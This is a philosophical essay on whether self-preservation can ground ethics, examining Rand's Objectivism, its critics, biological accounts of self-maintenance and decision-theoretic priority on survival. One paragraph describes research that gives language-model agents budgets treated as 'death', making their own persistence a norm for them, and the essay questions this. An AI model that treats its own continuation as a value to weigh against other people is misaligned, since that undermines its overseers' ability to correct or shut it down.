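# Self-preservation as a basis for moral concern: can it ground an adequate ethics?

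## What does it mean to base ethics on self-preservation?

An agent preserves itself when it acts so as to continue to exist, whether or not it is aware of doing so. Philosophers since the ancient Stoics have tried to base ethics on self-preservation. It is attractive as a starting point because hardly anyone disputes that agents act this way, while people dispute nearly everything else that moral theories start from, such as the commands of God or a goodness that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The difficulty is getting from self-preservation, which concerns only oneself, to moral rules that mostly protect other people.

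Suppose two strangers in a remote building depend on one generator to stay alive. Both could be patients on ventilators, or one could be a machine that would permanently lose its memory if its batteries ran down, and the problem would be the same. There is enough fuel to supply one of them for ten days or both for five. A truck should bring more on the fourth day, so both will probably live if they share. But the truck could be late, and one of them, the agent, can unplug the other's cable to make her fuel last twice as long. Does she have any reason not to, and if so, does that reason come from her own survival or from somewhere else?

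The conflict arises because each of them has a substrate, the physical body or hardware an agent needs to exist and act. Substrates need energy from outside, and there may not be enough of it. An agent that could exist without a substrate would not need the generator and would have no motive to touch the cable.

### Fact, value and norm

Basing ethics on self-preservation requires three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a claim of fact, that agents act to keep themselves in existence, as the agent does when she guards her own cable. The second is a claim of value, that survival is good for them, so staying alive is good for her. The third is a claim about norms, that they and others ought to act in certain ways because of this, so the stranger would do wrong if he cut the cable.

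The factual claim, that agents tend to preserve themselves, has the best support, and it does not require an agent that thinks about its future. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its own continued maintenance. The system tracks its physical states, compares them with the range in which it can go on functioning, and acts to keep them within it. On his account every organism does this, even bacteria and slime moulds, without any beliefs or desires about a self. Machines may not. Sims imagines one that recognises threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time yet lets them damage it, and he wants engineers to give such machines self-concern. An agent can therefore be good at its task without preserving itself at all. Humans also sometimes act against the tendency, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade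 to save the people around him. The tendency is very common but not universal, which is a problem for any ethics that needs every agent to have it.

The claim that survival is *good* for an agent goes beyond the claim that the agent tends to preserve itself. A thermostat keeps bringing a room back to its set temperature, but nobody thinks that temperature is good for the thermostat. Anyone who claims that survival is good for a living thing has to explain how it differs from a thermostat.

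A well-known warning from the Scottish philosopher David Hume applies to the step from fact to norm. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then, without notice, begin to write about what ought to be. He argued that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that whoever introduces it must give a reason. A little earlier, he gives the example of an oak that drops a seed. The sapling grows up beneath its parent, overtops it and destroys it. Merely by living and growing, it has done what a parricide does, yet nobody calls it wicked. Hume was attacking the theory that morality consists in relations that reason can detect, but the example is also a problem for anyone who hopes to derive moral judgments from the way living things stay alive. His complaint does not prove that the missing reason cannot exist, but it puts the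 burden of supplying one on whoever claims to have it.

### Whose reason is it?

Suppose that the agent preserves herself, that doing so is good for her, and that she ought to do it. Survival is just as good for the stranger, but whether that gives *her* a reason to leave his cable alone depends on what kind of reason survival provides.

An agent-relative reason refers back to the agent who has it, as "it would save my life" does. An agent-neutral reason contains no such reference: "it would save a life". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel, who wrote reasons out as general principles about a person *p* and an act or event *A*. Applied to survival, his scheme gives two candidates:

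- If *A* will keep *p* alive, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will keep someone alive, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The letter *p* appears in the condition of the upper principle, which makes the reason agent-relative. The principle is general, since it gives each occupant of the building a reason to survive, but it gives the agent no reason to care whether the stranger survives. The lower principle gives her as much reason to keep his cable in as her own. Self-preservation by itself gives her a reason to preserve only her own life. An ethics that starts there must either argue from it to a reason to preserve anyone's life, or show that concern for one's own life is enough.

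Even if an agent's survival is good, it takes a further argument to show that everyone has a reason to promote it. G. E. Moore pressed a similar point against egoists, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) gives C. D. Broad's reply that states of mind can be equally good whoever has them, while each person is properly concerned only with her own. Broad's position may be unattractive, but it does not contradict itself.

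Another distinction is between instrumental and non-instrumental concern. To care about something instrumentally is to care about it only because of what it does for oneself. If the stranger knows how to repair the generator, the agent has an excellent reason to keep him alive, but it is the same sort of reason she has to keep the generator dry. Non-instrumental concern is for the thing's own sake. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, illustrates the difference with a person and a painting. There may be a duty not to destroy either, but only the person matters for his own sake. *Moral Status* explains that a painting has no interests, so nothing can go well or badly for it. In these terms, moral concern means giving weight to another's interests when deciding what to do. The resource view excludes such concern because it holds that everything other than the agent matters only as a help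 or a threat to the agent's survival.

The two distinctions do not coincide. A father who saves a child because she is his daughter has an agent-relative reason, but he may be acting entirely for her sake. An ethics could therefore rely only on agent-relative reasons without becoming the resource view, if it could explain why an agent's relation to a stranger is anything like a father's relation to his daughter.

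A moral agent can recognise moral claims and act on them, while a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* points out that these are not the same class. A newborn baby is a patient long before she is an agent. She cannot bargain over the fuel, but it would be monstrous to pull out her cable for that reason.

### Survival is narrower than self-interest

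Most of the literature on selfish starting points is about egoism. Psychological egoism is the descriptive claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. Ethical egoism holds that a person morally ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximises her self-interest. Rational egoism makes the same claim about what she ought to do without qualification. Each form needs an account of self-interest, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main accounts identify it with satisfied desires, with things such as knowledge or virtue that are worth having whether or not one wants them, or with some mixture. None of these accounts equates self-interest with survival alone.

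In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished egoism from self-preservation. He reserved "egoism" for the pursuit of one's own greatest pleasure, and observed that Hobbes's first rule of conduct serves self-preservation instead. Sidgwick counted every kind of enjoyment or satisfaction as pleasure, whatever its source. An egoist may therefore climb dangerous mountains, or refuse a treatment that would extend her life by one wretched year, while an agent that cares only about continuing to exist would do neither.

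This makes self-preservation a harder starting point for ethics than egoism. An egoist can count friendship as part of her own welfare, but a pure self-preserver values a friend only for what he adds to her chances of survival. However, self-preservation avoids one old objection to egoism. Joseph Butler argued that a person who gets welfare from, say, a game must first want to play it for its own sake, so welfare cannot be all she wants. Survival doesn't rely on such desires, because a person can stay alive without wanting anything for its own sake.

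Self-preservation has to mean continuing to exist, and anyone who thinks that the self extends beyond the individual has to argue for it. Sidgwick noticed how readily people stretch the word "self": artists have described their work as self-realisation, and moralists have described the sacrifice of inclination to duty in the same way. If preserving oneself means that, a soldier who covers a grenade with his body preserves himself, and the claim that ethics rests on self-preservation no longer rules anything out. Psychological egoism fails in the same way when its defenders define self-interest as whatever a person most wants, because the soldier who covers the grenade is then as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it.

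### Four tests of an adequate ethics

To ground an ethics is to give the reason its rules hold, which is different from explaining what causes people to follow them. Whether a proposed ground is adequate depends on four tests, which concern authority, content, scope and right reason.

*Authority* concerns why moral rules bind us. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) calls this "the normative question": what justifies the claims that morality makes on us? Bernard Mandeville suggested that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. This may be right as history, but a person who came to believe it would stop feeling bound by morality. Good advice isn't enough to create an obligation either. A professor can give any philosophy student excellent reasons to study logic, but she can require only the students in her own department to take the course. The power to punish is also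 not enough. Korsgaard argues that if obligation consisted in that power, a crime that someone got away with would not be a crime.

Few agents ask why they should avoid dying, which counts in favor of self-preservation on this test. But Korsgaard also imagines a case in which morality requires a person to face death rather than do a certain thing, and that person's own survival can hardly justify the demand.

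*Content* is what the rules forbid, which should at least include killing, theft and betrayal. An argument that firmly bound the agent to the conclusion that she must unplug the stranger would have authority but the wrong content.

*Scope* concerns whom the rules protect. Self-interested arguments for decent conduct usually appeal to the benefits of cooperation. If I break my promises, others will stop trusting me and may attack me. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such arguments cover only people who can cooperate or retaliate. A passer-by who could save a drowning man and get only a wet sleeve still has a duty to save him, even if the man could never repay him.

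An ethics gives the *right reason* against an act if it implies that the act wrongs the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging someone, and reports an argument by Joel Feinberg that shows the difference. If adults do not treat infants tenderly, the infants may grow up to mistreat them. That may be a good reason to be kind to infants, but it is not a reason to be kind for their sake, and it leaves out what is wrong with cruelty to them.

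Most of the difficulty comes from the conflict between authority and right reason. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, described a man who wonders whether there is really a reason to do what he has always thought he ought to do, or whether he might as well just try to have a good time. Prichard thought that nothing could answer him. "Because it is your duty" assumes what he doubts, and "because it will make you happy" is irrelevant, since that is not why he should do it. Replacing happiness with survival leaves the dilemma unchanged. Korsgaard accepts that the question is hard but denies that it is a mistake to ask it, because a person of whom morality demands a great sacrifice is entitled to know what justifies the demand.

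The last two tests build concern for others into the standard of success, and a defender of self-preservation might object that this is unfair. The objection has some force. Sidgwick thought there were strong grounds for holding that simple egoism cannot yield a system that satisfies the moral consciousness of mankind in general, and a determined egoist can consistently reply that the fault lies with that moral consciousness. But the tests are meant to show whether self-preservation can ground what people recognise as an ethics, and a theory that permits killing the powerless at will replaces that ethics instead of grounding it.

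### Five cases

Five variations on the generator bring out the differences between one theory and another.

1. An equal stranger. Each occupant can reach the other's cable, and both know it.
2. A powerless stranger. He is unconscious. He can repair nothing, agree to nothing and threaten nobody, and no one will come asking after him.
3. An undetectable betrayal. The two have agreed to share the fuel equally. The agent finds that she can take more than her share at night, and nobody will ever know.
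4. A partner no longer useful. The stranger has spent three days keeping a faulty generator running. He has now mended it, and from here on he only uses up fuel.
5. A rescue that risks one's life. The stranger's cable has come loose in a flooded cellar. The agent could reconnect it, and she might die doing so.

The equal stranger is the easiest case for a self-preserver, because peace clearly serves them both. The next three cases remove, one at a time, the stranger's power, his knowledge of what she does and his usefulness to her. Each change removes a reason she had for treating him well. The rescue is a different kind of case. Many moral theories treat a sacrifice on that scale as admirable but beyond duty, so an adequate ethics need not require it. But it should be able to explain why the agent who goes down to the cellar has not simply made a mistake.

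### Four routes

There are four main ways to get from self-preservation to moral rules that might be adequate. Survival can serve as the standard of value, so that "good" means what sustains a life and "bad" means what threatens it, as the novelist Ayn Rand held. On the contract view, which goes back to Hobbes, moral rules are those that self-interested agents would each gain by accepting. On the enlarged-self view, others matter because the self that an agent preserves wholly or partly includes them. This idea has roots in the Stoics and Spinoza, who both based their ethics on the striving of things to preserve themselves, as Viljanen explains in *Striving*. The generalisation argument is that anyone who claims protection for himself must, to be consistent, grant it to relevantly similar others. All four compete with the view that an agent owes strangers respect, meaning that their standing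 limits what she may do to them whether or not they are useful to her.

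## Does the fact that living things preserve themselves make survival good?

The novelist Ayn Rand, who called her philosophy Objectivism, thought that it does. In "The Objectivist Ethics", Rand (1961) complained that moral philosophers had argued about which code of values people should accept without asking why they need one at all. She answered that people need values because they can die. Matter changes form but never goes out of existence, whereas an organism dies unless it keeps acting to stay alive. Rand concluded that whatever furthers an organism's life is good for it and whatever threatens its life is bad. Plants automatically do what their survival requires, and animals have pleasure, pain and perception to guide them. Human beings have to work out by reasoning what their survival requires, and Rand thought that this was the job of ethics.

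The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, divides Ayn Rand's argument into thirteen steps. Rand never states steps 7 and 10, but her conclusions don't follow without them.

1. Things are valuable only to someone or something. Nothing is simply valuable.
2. A thing can be valuable to an entity only if that entity faces alternatives.
3. Non-living things face no alternatives.
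4. So only living things have values.
5. Whatever an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it.
6. Every living thing acts to maintain its life as an end in itself.
7. It acts to gain or keep nothing else as an end in itself.
8. So its own life, and nothing else, is valuable for its own sake to each living thing.
9. So life is the only thing valuable for its own sake.
10. Everyone should always do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself.
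11. So everyone should always do whatever promotes his own life.
12. A person can live only if he is rational.
13. So everyone should be completely rational.

### The indestructible robot

Rand supports the claim that only living things have values by imagining a robot that moves and acts but cannot be changed, damaged or destroyed. She argues that the robot would have nothing to gain or lose, so nothing could be for it or against it, and it could have no interests or goals.

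Rand's robot may lack much more than the ability to die. Huemer points out that it might have no values because it isn't conscious, or because it is conscious but has no feelings or desires. To test Rand's claim, we need a robot that cannot die but is otherwise like us, so Huemer imagines one that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and wants to learn philosophy. This robot seems to have plenty to gain and lose. Its friends might die, for example. Rand could exclude it because she stipulates that nothing can change her robot in any respect, but a robot that never changed couldn't move about.

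Robert Nozick asked in "On the Randian Argument" (1971) why the robot could not read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find it convincing and act on its values. The Objectivist Harry Binswanger answered him in a 1977 letter, published on the website Check Your Premises. Suppose the robot puts stones into piles and leaves footprints as it moves around. Binswanger thinks nothing makes the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect, because neither makes any difference to the robot. A heart also does two things, circulating blood and making a sound, but we count circulation as its function partly because the organism needs it. On this view, we can identify an agent's goals only by what benefits its life, so an agent that cannot die has no goals.

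This is a better argument than Rand's own, but we can also tell a goal from an effect by seeing how the robot responds to interference. If it rebuilds a pile that someone knocks over, and goes around a wall that blocks its way to the stones, but does nothing when rain washes away its footprints, then the piles are its goal. Even the thermostat has a goal by this test.

A robot could therefore have goals and still have nothing to gain or lose. Feeling would more plausibly change that than mortality would, since even an immortal being with a permanent toothache would benefit from relief. Binswanger excludes pleasure and pain from the example because he thinks that they too depend on life, and in animals they probably do serve survival. Rand mentions children born without the capacity to feel pain, who are in danger because they don't notice their injuries. That danger may explain why animals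 feel pain, but it doesn't show that pain is bad only when it is a sign of danger to life. A dying patient whose pain no longer warns her of anything still has a reason to want it to stop.

Ordinary robots also pose a difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* reports Nozick's objection that Rand assumes what she needs to prove: that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Real robots can break, sometimes because of their own failures. If facing destruction makes values possible, then a machine that will lose its memory when its batteries run down has values too.

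### Being alive as a condition of valuing

Suppose the robot example succeeded, and only living things could value anything. It still wouldn't follow that being alive is what is valuable, or that it is what living things value most or should value most. A necessary condition for something good need not be good itself. For example, a person can't be rescued unless he is in danger, but being in danger isn't good for him.

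A more careful version of the argument starts from the principle that anyone who has a reason to pursue an end has a reason to secure what it requires. If it matters that a writer finishes her book, and she must stay alive to finish it, then her staying alive matters too. This gives most people a reason to stay alive most of the time. But on this argument her life matters because the book does, which is the opposite of what Rand wanted to show. The reason also no longer applies once the end can be achieved without the person. A mother must be alive to want her children to survive and to act on that wish, but she need not be alive afterwards for them to survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection by the philosopher Eric Mack. A person could agree that there is no value without life and still regard her survival as a means to a life devoted to the glory of God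 or to the environment.

Rand also argues from the structure of means and ends. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, observes that most of the things we value, such as prosperity, seem worth having for the sake of something else. Rand thinks that a chain of such reasons cannot go on for ever, so there must be an ultimate end, and that this end is life. But even if every chain must end somewhere, it doesn't follow that they all end in the same place. One might end in a person's life, another in her friend's happiness and a third in understanding a proof.

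Binswanger replies that there is no "spare time" in regard to life, because whatever a person does uses energy and resources that she could have used to survive. Every pursuit therefore either helps her life or works against it. This is close to true, but it shows only that we can measure any choice by its effect on survival. We can also measure almost any choice by its effect on a person's bank balance, and we don't conclude that money is the ultimate value. Objectivists add that consistently pursuing any other ultimate end would lead to death. Perhaps it would, but that is a decisive objection only if survival already comes first.

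### From pursuing life to its being good

Steps 5 to 8 are a separate argument for the same conclusion, based on what organisms do. Rand defines value as "that which one acts to gain and/or keep" and says that organisms act to keep themselves alive.

Huemer objects that "value" can mean either what someone values or what is in fact valuable. An alcoholic who acts to get another drink values the drink, but it may be very bad for him. If Rand means what someone values, her definition is roughly right, but it leads only to the conclusion that organisms pursue their own lives. If she means what is in fact valuable, the definition is false. Rand can't easily deny this, since she thinks many people act for their own destruction and are wrong to do so.

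The claim that every organism acts to maintain its life is ambiguous too. In a footnote, Rand says that an amoeba's functions are "goal-directed" only in the sense that they result in preserving its life. But animals' actions also result in body heat and offspring. Huemer adds that a rock gains kinetic energy as it rolls downhill, so on this definition kinetic energy would be one of the rock's values. If Rand instead means goals in the ordinary sense, an amoeba has none, and creatures with goals often have several. People, for instance, want happiness for its own sake rather than as a way to live longer.

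I find some of Huemer's other objections less damaging. He denies that things must be at risk to be valuable, since a million dollars that I was certain to receive tomorrow, whatever I did, would still be good for me. That seems right, but Rand could restrict her theory to values that guide action. He also objects that she merely assumes that value is always value *for* someone, but anyone who starts from self-preservation is likely to assume this too.

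His most serious objection is to step 10, which says that everyone should always promote what is valuable for himself. This is egoism, the doctrine that Rand claimed to prove. Even if she had shown that each person's life is the only thing good for that person, an altruist could accept all of the first nine steps and start serving other people's lives instead of their pleasures.

The same gap appears in Rand's claim that each person is an end in himself, so that nobody may sacrifice him to others. Huemer argues that if Smith's life is an end only for Smith, Jones has no reason not to use him. If it is an end without qualification, Rand has given up her view that value is always value for someone, and Jones seems to have a reason to promote Smith's life as well as his own.

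### Survival as a human being

To derive moral rules from survival, Rand needs step 12, which says that a person can live only if he is rational. Taken literally, this is false, since people who are sometimes irrational usually survive. A person who is hardly ever rational will probably die, but that supports only being rational on the whole. The need to survive supports honesty even less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Stalin and Mao kept themselves alive through terror, myth and bribery. Rand concedes that people can survive by looting, but says they can do so only because their victims think and produce. That is true, but it doesn't give a looter who expects to keep finding victims a reason to stop.

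Rand's official standard, however, is survival "qua man", the life proper to a rational being, and a looter doesn't have that. Huemer objects that this shifts the argument from whether one exists to how one lives. Rand also needs to say what makes a life proper to a rational being. If it is whatever keeps him in existence, her standard is mere survival again, and if it is something else, she has to argue for it separately.

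Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen tried to justify the change in "Nozick on the Randian Argument" (1978), a reply to Nozick. The blog post *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008) sets out their argument, which starts from the premise that life is an ultimate end for any living thing. Every living thing is of some particular kind, so its ultimate value is life as that kind of thing. Human beings are rational animals, so the ultimate value for each person is life as a rational animal, which requires at least acting on conceptual judgments. In *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Rasmussen described the approach as part of a "life-based approach to natural teleology".

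The blog post objects to the inference by pointing out that every human being exists in some place, but we can't conclude from this that her location determines what it is for her to live well. Similarly, every living thing belongs to a kind, but this doesn't show that its good is to be an excellent member of that kind. The argument shifts the meaning of "life" from continued existence to flourishing.

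The argument achieves something on one reading. If a person is essentially a rational animal, she would stop existing if she permanently lost her reason, so she could preserve herself only by preserving it. But this requires her only to keep the capacity to reason, which a thief also has and may use to plan a burglary. Den Uyl and Rasmussen have in any case moved away from Rand. Their *More Different Than You Think* (2024) emphasizes the differences between Objectivist ethics and their own view, which they call Individualistic Perfectionism.

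Binswanger defends survival qua man in a different way. An individual's purpose is her own life, he says, and "man's life" is only the standard by which she works out what serves it. She needs general principles because she can't foresee all the consequences of her actions, much as a doctor relies on what is healthy for human beings in general. He concedes that if people could foresee everything, it would be enough to tell them to do whatever most benefited their lives. This defense avoids Huemer's charge of changing the subject, but it reduces the moral rules to rules of thumb. In the undetectable betrayal, the agent already knows the consequences, so she has little need of the rule.

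### Norms without purposes

Theoretical biologists and philosophers of biology have a more careful version of Rand's idea, which doesn't depend on her ethics. It begins with autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for a system whose processes produce the parts that carry them out. A bacterium's chemistry, for example, builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) trace how later writers, including Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, added that what such a system does is good or bad relative to its own continued existence.

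The reason is that the system has to stay active to exist. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself soon ceases to exist, whereas a thermostat that stops regulating the temperature stays on the wall. A defender of survival's value needs this difference. It also gives a meaning to malfunction. On Moreno and Mossio's account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps to maintain the body that in turn maintains the heart. A heart that fails to pump is failing by a standard that comes from its own organism, regardless of what anyone wants from it.

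Self-maintenance alone is not enough to make survival good for something, though. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and few people would say that anything is good for a flame. Di Paolo answered that an organism also has what he called adaptivity, meaning that it regulates its own states in relation to the limits within which it can survive. This is close to what Sims calls self-concern. The flame burns in the same way until the wax is gone, while many bacteria change their behaviour as food runs short. Adaptivity also distinguishes organisms from the storm cloud in Huemer's example, which lasts only as long as it absorbs water vapour but doesn't respond to running low by absorbing more.

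The system need not be biological. Masumori and colleagues built six agents out of large language models, programs trained on text to generate more of it, and gave each a monthly budget. Every action uses some of the budget, and the researchers treat running out as death, which they say makes persistence normative for the agent. But they set that limit themselves, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy disintegrates whether or not anyone calls that death. It is not obvious that researchers can make something bad for a system by adopting a rule about it.

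### A bacterium, a tumour and a tapeworm

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs and then tumbles in a random direction. When the sugar concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the sugar. Sugar is good for it in a straightforward sense, because it needs energy to keep going. It also swims towards certain chemicals that resemble its food but cannot feed it, so these are not good for it. The theory can therefore distinguish what an organism pursues from what is good for it, which Rand's definition of value could not.

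The fact that something is good for a living thing doesn't show that anyone ought to bring it about. A bacterium can't consider reasons, so there is no point in telling it that it ought to swim towards sugar, and nobody else has to help it get there. Antibiotics are bad for the bacteria infecting a patient, but that is no objection to prescribing them. Hans Jonas and Paul Taylor argued that we owe living things moral consideration because they have a good of their own, but they needed more than the fact that living things maintain themselves to reach that conclusion.

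Tumours raise the question of which system sets the norm. A tumour can stimulate the growth of blood vessels that feed it, and its cells can evade the immune system. A good blood supply seems to be good for the tumour and bad for the patient. A defender of the theory could say that a tumour isn't organised enough to count as a separate system. That is often plausible, since most tumours depend completely on the patient and die when the patient does. It is harder to say this of a venereal tumour of dogs that passes from animal to animal and has outlived the dog it started in by thousands of years. If this tumour does count as a system, its good still gives a vet no reason to hesitate before removing it.

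A tapeworm is undeniably an organism. It lives in another animal's intestine and absorbs the food its host has digested. Staying attached is good for the worm and may be bad for the host, and further facts about self-maintenance don't settle which of them should win. Binswanger argues that people who live as parasites must be wrong because their policy works only if other people follow a different one. But the tapeworm's way of life also works only because other animals feed themselves, and it is still the life proper to a tapeworm. He can reply that all human beings share one basic means of survival, reason, so they should all act on the same principles. But everybody could hold a principle such as "produce when you must and take when you safely can", even if they could not all act on the second half at once.

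In each of these cases, the biology establishes what is good for the organism, but it does so equally for creatures we have good reason to kill. "Good for it" is therefore a claim about the organism's needs, and someone can accept that claim without having any reason to act on it.

### What selection favours

Biologists also object to the idea that organisms are built to survive, because natural selection favours traits that spread copies of the genes responsible for them, and survival matters only so far as it helps spread those genes. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Animals of many species risk death to protect their young or their group.

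William Hamilton worked out that a gene that makes its bearer help a relative tends to spread when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene. Suppose an animal dies to save three full siblings who would otherwise have died childless, and each of the four could expect two offspring. The helper loses two offspring and the siblings gain six in total. Since *r* is one half for full siblings, *rb* is three, which is more than two, so the gene can spread even though it caused its bearer's death.

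This refutes the claim that everything in an organism serves the single goal of keeping it alive. Huemer says that if we go by what selection has shaped organisms to do, their ultimate "value" would be the reproduction of their genes. This doesn't refute the theory of self-maintaining systems, because that theory derives an organism's good from how the organism works now, not from how its ancestors evolved. But the theory has an awkward consequence. A salmon's eggs do nothing to keep her alive, so if her good is her own continuation, spawning is bad for her. I think a defender should accept this, and say that what a creature has evolved to do may not be good for it.

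Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, by contrast, identifies what is valuable to an organism with what benefits its fitness. This appeals to anyone who wants to derive concern for others from self-interest. Selection for helping kin, returning favours and group success can make an organism's good include the good of certain others, and Felis argues that in humans the selection of cultures has extended it, in a certain respect, to everyone.

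But the theory gives the wrong results in other cases. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs its predecessor fathered, because their mothers then become fertile again sooner. On Felis's account, this is valuable to the lion. We can accept that about lions, but human beings may have evolved similar tendencies, and the fact that killing a stepchild spread somebody's genes would not count in its favour. Cultures can also succeed by conquering their neighbours. Felis himself says that even if natural selection has inclined us to believe that fairness is good, that does not establish that it is good. The same must hold for an inclination to care about all of humanity.

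### From "good for it" to "ought"

Rand thought she had closed the gap Hume pointed out between "is" and "ought." She wrote, "The fact that a living entity *is*, determines what it *ought* to do." But she still hasn't given the reason Hume asked for, because so far she has described only what the organism needs.

A naturalist, someone who thinks that values are part of the natural world, can answer Hume in two stages, the first of which is about value. "This oak needs water" is a factual claim, and a gardener who knows this fact knows something about what is good for the oak. It would be odd to say that he also needs a non-factual premise. Both the account of self-maintaining systems and the version of Rand's theory that the philosopher Tara Smith defends in *Viable Values* explain why there are facts about needs. According to *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, Smith holds that we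 have to value things because we have needs, and that we have needs because a living being's existence depends on its own continuous action. I think this part of the reply succeeds, at least for organisms.

The second stage is about action, and there the naturalist relies on the agent's own ends. If an agent wants to live and can't live without eating, she ought to eat. Nobody finds this "ought" mysterious. Binswanger says that every moral requirement is conditional in this way and that "there is no categorical imperative in the Objectivist ethics", meaning no command that holds regardless of what a person has chosen. On this view, the choice to live is pre-moral, so nobody is obligated to make it, but whoever makes it is committed to everything that living requires.

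The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma for this reply. If we ought to choose to live, then the argument starts from an "ought" instead of deriving one from facts alone. If we have no such obligation, then someone who chooses to die is outside morality altogether, and a suicide bomber does no wrong in killing innocent people. Binswanger has to accept the second alternative. He could rightly say that those of us who want to live have every reason to stop the bomber, but the same is true of a falling rock, and this reply leaves out that the bomber wrongs the people he kills.

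The dilemma can't be avoided by arguing that anyone who asks what she ought to do has already chosen to live. Someone deciding whether to attempt the rescue in the flooded cellar is asking whether to risk her life, so her question can't presuppose that she has decided to keep it.

The reply is more convincing for the agent who has clearly chosen to live. She ought to do what her survival requires, and she would be making a mistake if she carelessly let her cable come loose. But this "ought" rests on a choice about her own life. If the truck is late and her survival requires the stranger's share of the fuel, then by the same reasoning she ought to unplug him.

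## Can survival be the highest value?

Few people would deny that survival is one good among others. But if it is only that, the rest of ethics needs some other basis, so an ethics based on self-preservation has to give survival special weight. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, helps clarify what that weight could be. Almost nothing the agent does in the building is certain to kill her or to keep her alive, so she needs to know how much a small chance of dying matters, as well as how much death matters.

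Expected utility theory, the standard theory, gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. If living is worth 100 to the agent and dying 0, an option with a 5 per cent risk of death is worth 95. An agent whose preferences obey a handful of axioms, two of which matter here, will choose as if she were doing this sum.

- *Independence.* Suppose that she prefers *a* to *b*. As Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, states the axiom, she should then prefer a gamble that gives her *a* with probability *p* and otherwise *c* to one that gives her *b* with probability *p* and otherwise *c*.
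- *Continuity.* Suppose that she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. Then for some probability *p* she is indifferent between having *B* for certain and taking a gamble that gives her *A* with probability *p* and otherwise *C*. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble that might lead to it.

### Infinite weight

The most literal way to put survival above everything else is to give death a utility of minus infinity. Suppose an agent can either wade through a flooded cellar, with a 1 per cent risk of death, or grab a live cable, with a 99 per cent risk. Any nonzero chance of death then has an expected utility of minus infinity, and adding the value of the outcomes in which she survives makes no difference. The two options therefore tie, and so does staying in bed, which also carries some risk. A theory meant to make her protect her life gives her no reason to choose a safer option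 over a more dangerous one.

Someone who assigns death a value of minus infinity violates continuity. Suppose she prefers an evening with music to a silent evening, and prefers both to death. Continuity requires that she be indifferent between the silent evening and some gamble between music and death. But the gamble is infinitely bad however small the chance of death, so she is never indifferent. She also violates independence. Since she prefers life to death, she ought to prefer an even chance of living to certain death, but both have a value of minus infinity.

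Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, associate the problems of infinite payoffs with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs the finite burden of believing in God. But someone who tosses a coin and believes only if it lands heads also has a chance of heaven, so his expected reward is infinite too, the same as the believer's. Similarly, if death carries an infinite penalty, any two acts that each carry some chance of death are equally bad in expectation, however much the chances differ.

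### Strict priority

A defender can avoid these ties by comparing options first by the risk of death and considering everything else only when the risks are equal. Theorists call this a lexicographic ordering because words are ordered the same way in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. This ordering correctly ranks the cellar above the live cable, and it satisfies independence. But it still violates continuity, because no amount of music can make up for the slightest increase in risk.

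Violating the continuity axiom may not be irrational. People who defend the axiom often point out that we accept tiny risks of death for small gains, for example when we cross a busy road to look for a bargain. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) replies that what matters is whether refusing to cross must be unreasonable. Even if it is reasonable to take a risk of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> for a small improvement, it may also be reasonable to decline. This seems right, because a person who never leaves the house for fear of traffic leads a narrow life but doesn't contradict herself.

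The more serious problem is that strict priority would require her to sacrifice other people for tiny gains in her own safety. Suppose that unplugging the stranger would certainly kill him and would cut her own risk of death by one in a billion. If she has forty years left to live, that adds about a second and a quarter to her life expectancy. Strict priority would still require her to unplug him, even if a thousand strangers depended on the cable, because their deaths would count only when her options were equally good for her own survival.

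Someone who valued survival above everything else could act on her other interests, such as music, friendship and knowledge, only when choosing between options that carried exactly the same risk to her life, which hardly ever happens.

Minimising the risk of death also requires a cutoff date, since the agent will eventually die whatever she does. If the cutoff is ten days from now, she should prefer a medicine that is certain to keep her alive for ten days but kills her on the eleventh to one that carries a one-in-a-billion risk of death today and otherwise gives her forty years. Maximising life expectancy avoids this absurdity, but then one second of her expected life matters more than a stranger's whole life.

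If she ignores any change in risk smaller than, say, one in a million, she isn't putting survival first, because a million independent risks just under that size add up to about a 63 per cent chance of death. And if she accepts one of these risks for the stranger's sake, she is giving his life some weight against her own safety.

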